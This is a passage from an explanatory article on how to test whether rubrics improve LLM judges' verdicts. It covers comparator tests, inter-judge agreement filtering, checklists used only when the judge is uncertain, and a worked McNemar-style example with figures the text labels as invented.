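| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Rubric texts | 72% | 40% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Answers | 84% | 91% | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | Rubric texts | 36% | 15% | 34% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | Answers | 77% | 76% | 65% |

When the comparators judged the rubrics by their text, they did worse than the 50% expected from guessing in five of six tests, perhaps because the altered rubric looked more complete. They did better than guessing in every test when they compared answers instead. This is strong evidence that a criterion's effects can be easier to recognise than its faults, though it depends on the assumption that the added criteria really were harmful.

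Judges were also more accurate with the finished rubrics than with rubrics from other methods. Average accuracy over nine sets of preference pairs was 79.2% with the finished rubrics, 74.3% when the comparator read rubric texts, and 71.1% with rubrics written in a single attempt. Using only the first pair of answers gave 76.1%, and only the second, 77.3%. None of these comparisons includes a judge without a rubric, so they rank ways of writing rubrics but don't show whether using a rubric helps.

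The method depends on the comparator judging well. Yang and colleagues warn that it may misjudge answers it can't verify, such as complex code. Of the nine sets, JudgeBench's coding questions showed the smallest gain over single-attempt rubrics, at 1.4 points, though a difference that small could be chance. A comparator that favors thorough answers may pick the longer answer in both comparisons for the criterion "explains its advice in detail", so the rubric from the train example that rewards length would pass. Every later judge using that rubric would then apply the comparator's bias.

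### Agreement between judges

Agreement is easier to measure, because it needs only several judges and some unlabelled answers. If judges often disagree about a criterion, its wording may be unclear, and a developer can rewrite or drop it.

*Agreement Without Alignment* tests rewriting. Five judges from three companies marked a sample of answers, and Claude Opus 5.5 clarified the criteria they disagreed about most. As a control, it also clarified an equal number of other criteria in the same way. On SummEval, a set of news summaries that experts have rated, the results were:

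| Rubric | Agreement between judges | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.577 | 0.501 |
| Most disputed criteria clarified | 0.646 | 0.494 |
| Other criteria clarified | 0.572 | 0.516 |

The first column gives Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement. The second gives Kendall's tau, which compares the judges' ranking of the summaries with the experts'. Clarifying the disputed criteria increased agreement among the judges but had no detectable effect on their agreement with experts. On medical conversations and chatbot dialogues, it had no clear effect on either kind of agreement.

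The likely reason is that disagreement shows where a criterion is ambiguous but not which reading the experts intended. When the editor chooses a reading, all the judges adopt it. A few human labels could help identify the intended one.

Dropping disputed criteria seems to work better. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, estimate how consistently judges can apply a criterion as

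(1 + answers on which all judges agree) / (2 + answers judged)

They keep the criterion if the estimate reaches a chosen threshold. Unanimity on nine answers out of ten gives an estimate of 10/12, or 0.83, while unanimity on five gives 0.50. Adding 1 to the numerator and 2 to the denominator keeps the estimate away from 0 and 1 when there are few answers. On JudgmentBench, the benchmark of legal work, this filter raised agreement with human labels, measured by Cohen's kappa, from 0.604 to 0.743. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

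The two results are compatible because a rewritten criterion still affects the score, while dropping a criterion also removes the judges' errors on it. Suppose judges are right 95% of the time on 70 clear criteria and 60% of the time on 30 unclear ones. Dropping the unclear criteria raises their overall accuracy from 84.5% to 95% without changing any verdict. If the 0.743 covers only the criteria that were kept, some of the improvement probably arose this way.

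This kind of filter doesn't show whether the remaining criteria still pick the better answer. It may discard some of the most important criteria, since demanding requirements are often hard to judge. Chen, Sun and colleagues call consistent judging necessary but not sufficient for experts to endorse a criterion. In the train example, every judge could agree on whether a train arrives before 14:20, even though that is the wrong deadline. The method also needs at least three judges, because with two it provides no information beyond their ordinary rate of agreement.

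### The judge's own uncertainty

A developer can also check whether the judge needs a rubric at all, without evaluating the rubric itself. Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, use a checklist only when the judge's verdicts without one are inconsistent. This method requires repeated judgments, but no labels beyond those needed to choose a threshold.

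For preference pairs, the judge picks the better answer ten times without a checklist, five times with the answers in each order. If the less popular answer gets at least k votes, the judge chooses again with the checklist. With k set to 3, the judge uses the checklist after a 7–3 split but not after an 8–2 split. Furuhashi and colleagues tried every k from 1 to 5 on 885 pairs, using eight judges and checklists that GPT-4o wrote in six ways.

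Using checklists selectively made a statistically significant difference in 20 of the 48 combinations of judge and checklist type. For five of the eight judges, including GPT-4o, it often did better than always or never using them, though never using them was the worst setting for six judges on these pairs.

For direct scoring, judges rated 250 answers from 1 to 5, using a checklist when the standard deviation of ten scores reached a threshold between 0.3 and 0.7. Using checklists selectively made no significant difference in any of the 48 combinations. This test had fewer cases and less reliable labels than the test on preference pairs. Human annotators agreed on more than 90% of the pairs, but their direct scores correlated at only 0.35 on the easier prompts and 0.52 on the harder ones.

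The rule can help even though it ignores the checklist's content. When a judge's votes split 5–5, it has no better than an even chance of being right, so a misleading checklist can lower its accuracy by at most 50 percentage points, and a helpful one can raise it by as much. When a judge votes 10–0 and is usually right, a checklist can lower its accuracy by more than it can raise it. But the rule never corrects a confident mistake, and it applies bad checklists in the cases where the judge is most easily swayed by them.

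Furuhashi and colleagues also looked for harmful criteria by removing one criterion at a time from checklists that had moved Qwen2.5-7B's judgments away from people's. On the preference pairs, removing a criterion helped in 42% of cases, usually only slightly. When the researchers themselves read a sample of the harmful criteria, they considered over 85% usable.

### A check on 200 labelled pairs

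A developer with 200 labelled pairs can measure a rubric's utility directly. Suppose a travel company has written one rubric for all its advice. The same judge decides every pair without the rubric and then with it, under the same settings. All the figures here are invented.

| | Right with the rubric | Wrong with the rubric | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without it | 118 | 12 | 130 |
| Wrong without it | 26 | 44 | 70 |
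| Total | 144 | 56 | 200 |

The rubric corrects 26 verdicts and spoils 12. Accuracy rises from 65% to 72%, so the rubric's utility is +7 points on these pairs. A different sample of pairs would give a different figure, and the standard error estimates how much it would vary:

√(26 + 12 − (26 − 12)²/200) / 200 = 0.030

The 95% interval runs from 1 to 13 points, about two standard errors either side of the estimate. The rubric probably helps, but the gain could be very small. Treating the two accuracies as coming from separate sets of pairs would give a wider interval, from −2 to 16 points, because the calculation would not account for the 162 pairs on which the rubric changed nothing.

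Asgari and colleagues compare versions of a rubric with the exact McNemar test, which uses only the 38 verdicts that changed. If the rubric had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 26 to 12 would occur about 3% of the time. Some changes may be ordinary variation in the judge, and a second run without the rubric would show how many verdicts change anyway.

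Detecting a smaller gain takes far more data. If a rubric changed the same share of verdicts but raised accuracy by only two points, the company would need about 1,800 pairs before the interval excluded zero. Testing many rubrics on the same pairs also makes a false positive more likely. If 20 rubrics had no effect and their results were independent, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one seemed to help by this standard.

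The total can also hide a group of cases where the rubric makes the verdicts worse. Suppose 40 of the pairs concern travel health, and the rubric corrects 2 of those verdicts and spoils 9. On the other 160 pairs, it corrects 24 and spoils 3. Before deciding to use the rubric for everything except health, the company should label more health questions and test the rubric on those. Eleven changes would split at least that unevenly about 7% of the time by chance, and the company noticed the pattern only after looking at the results.
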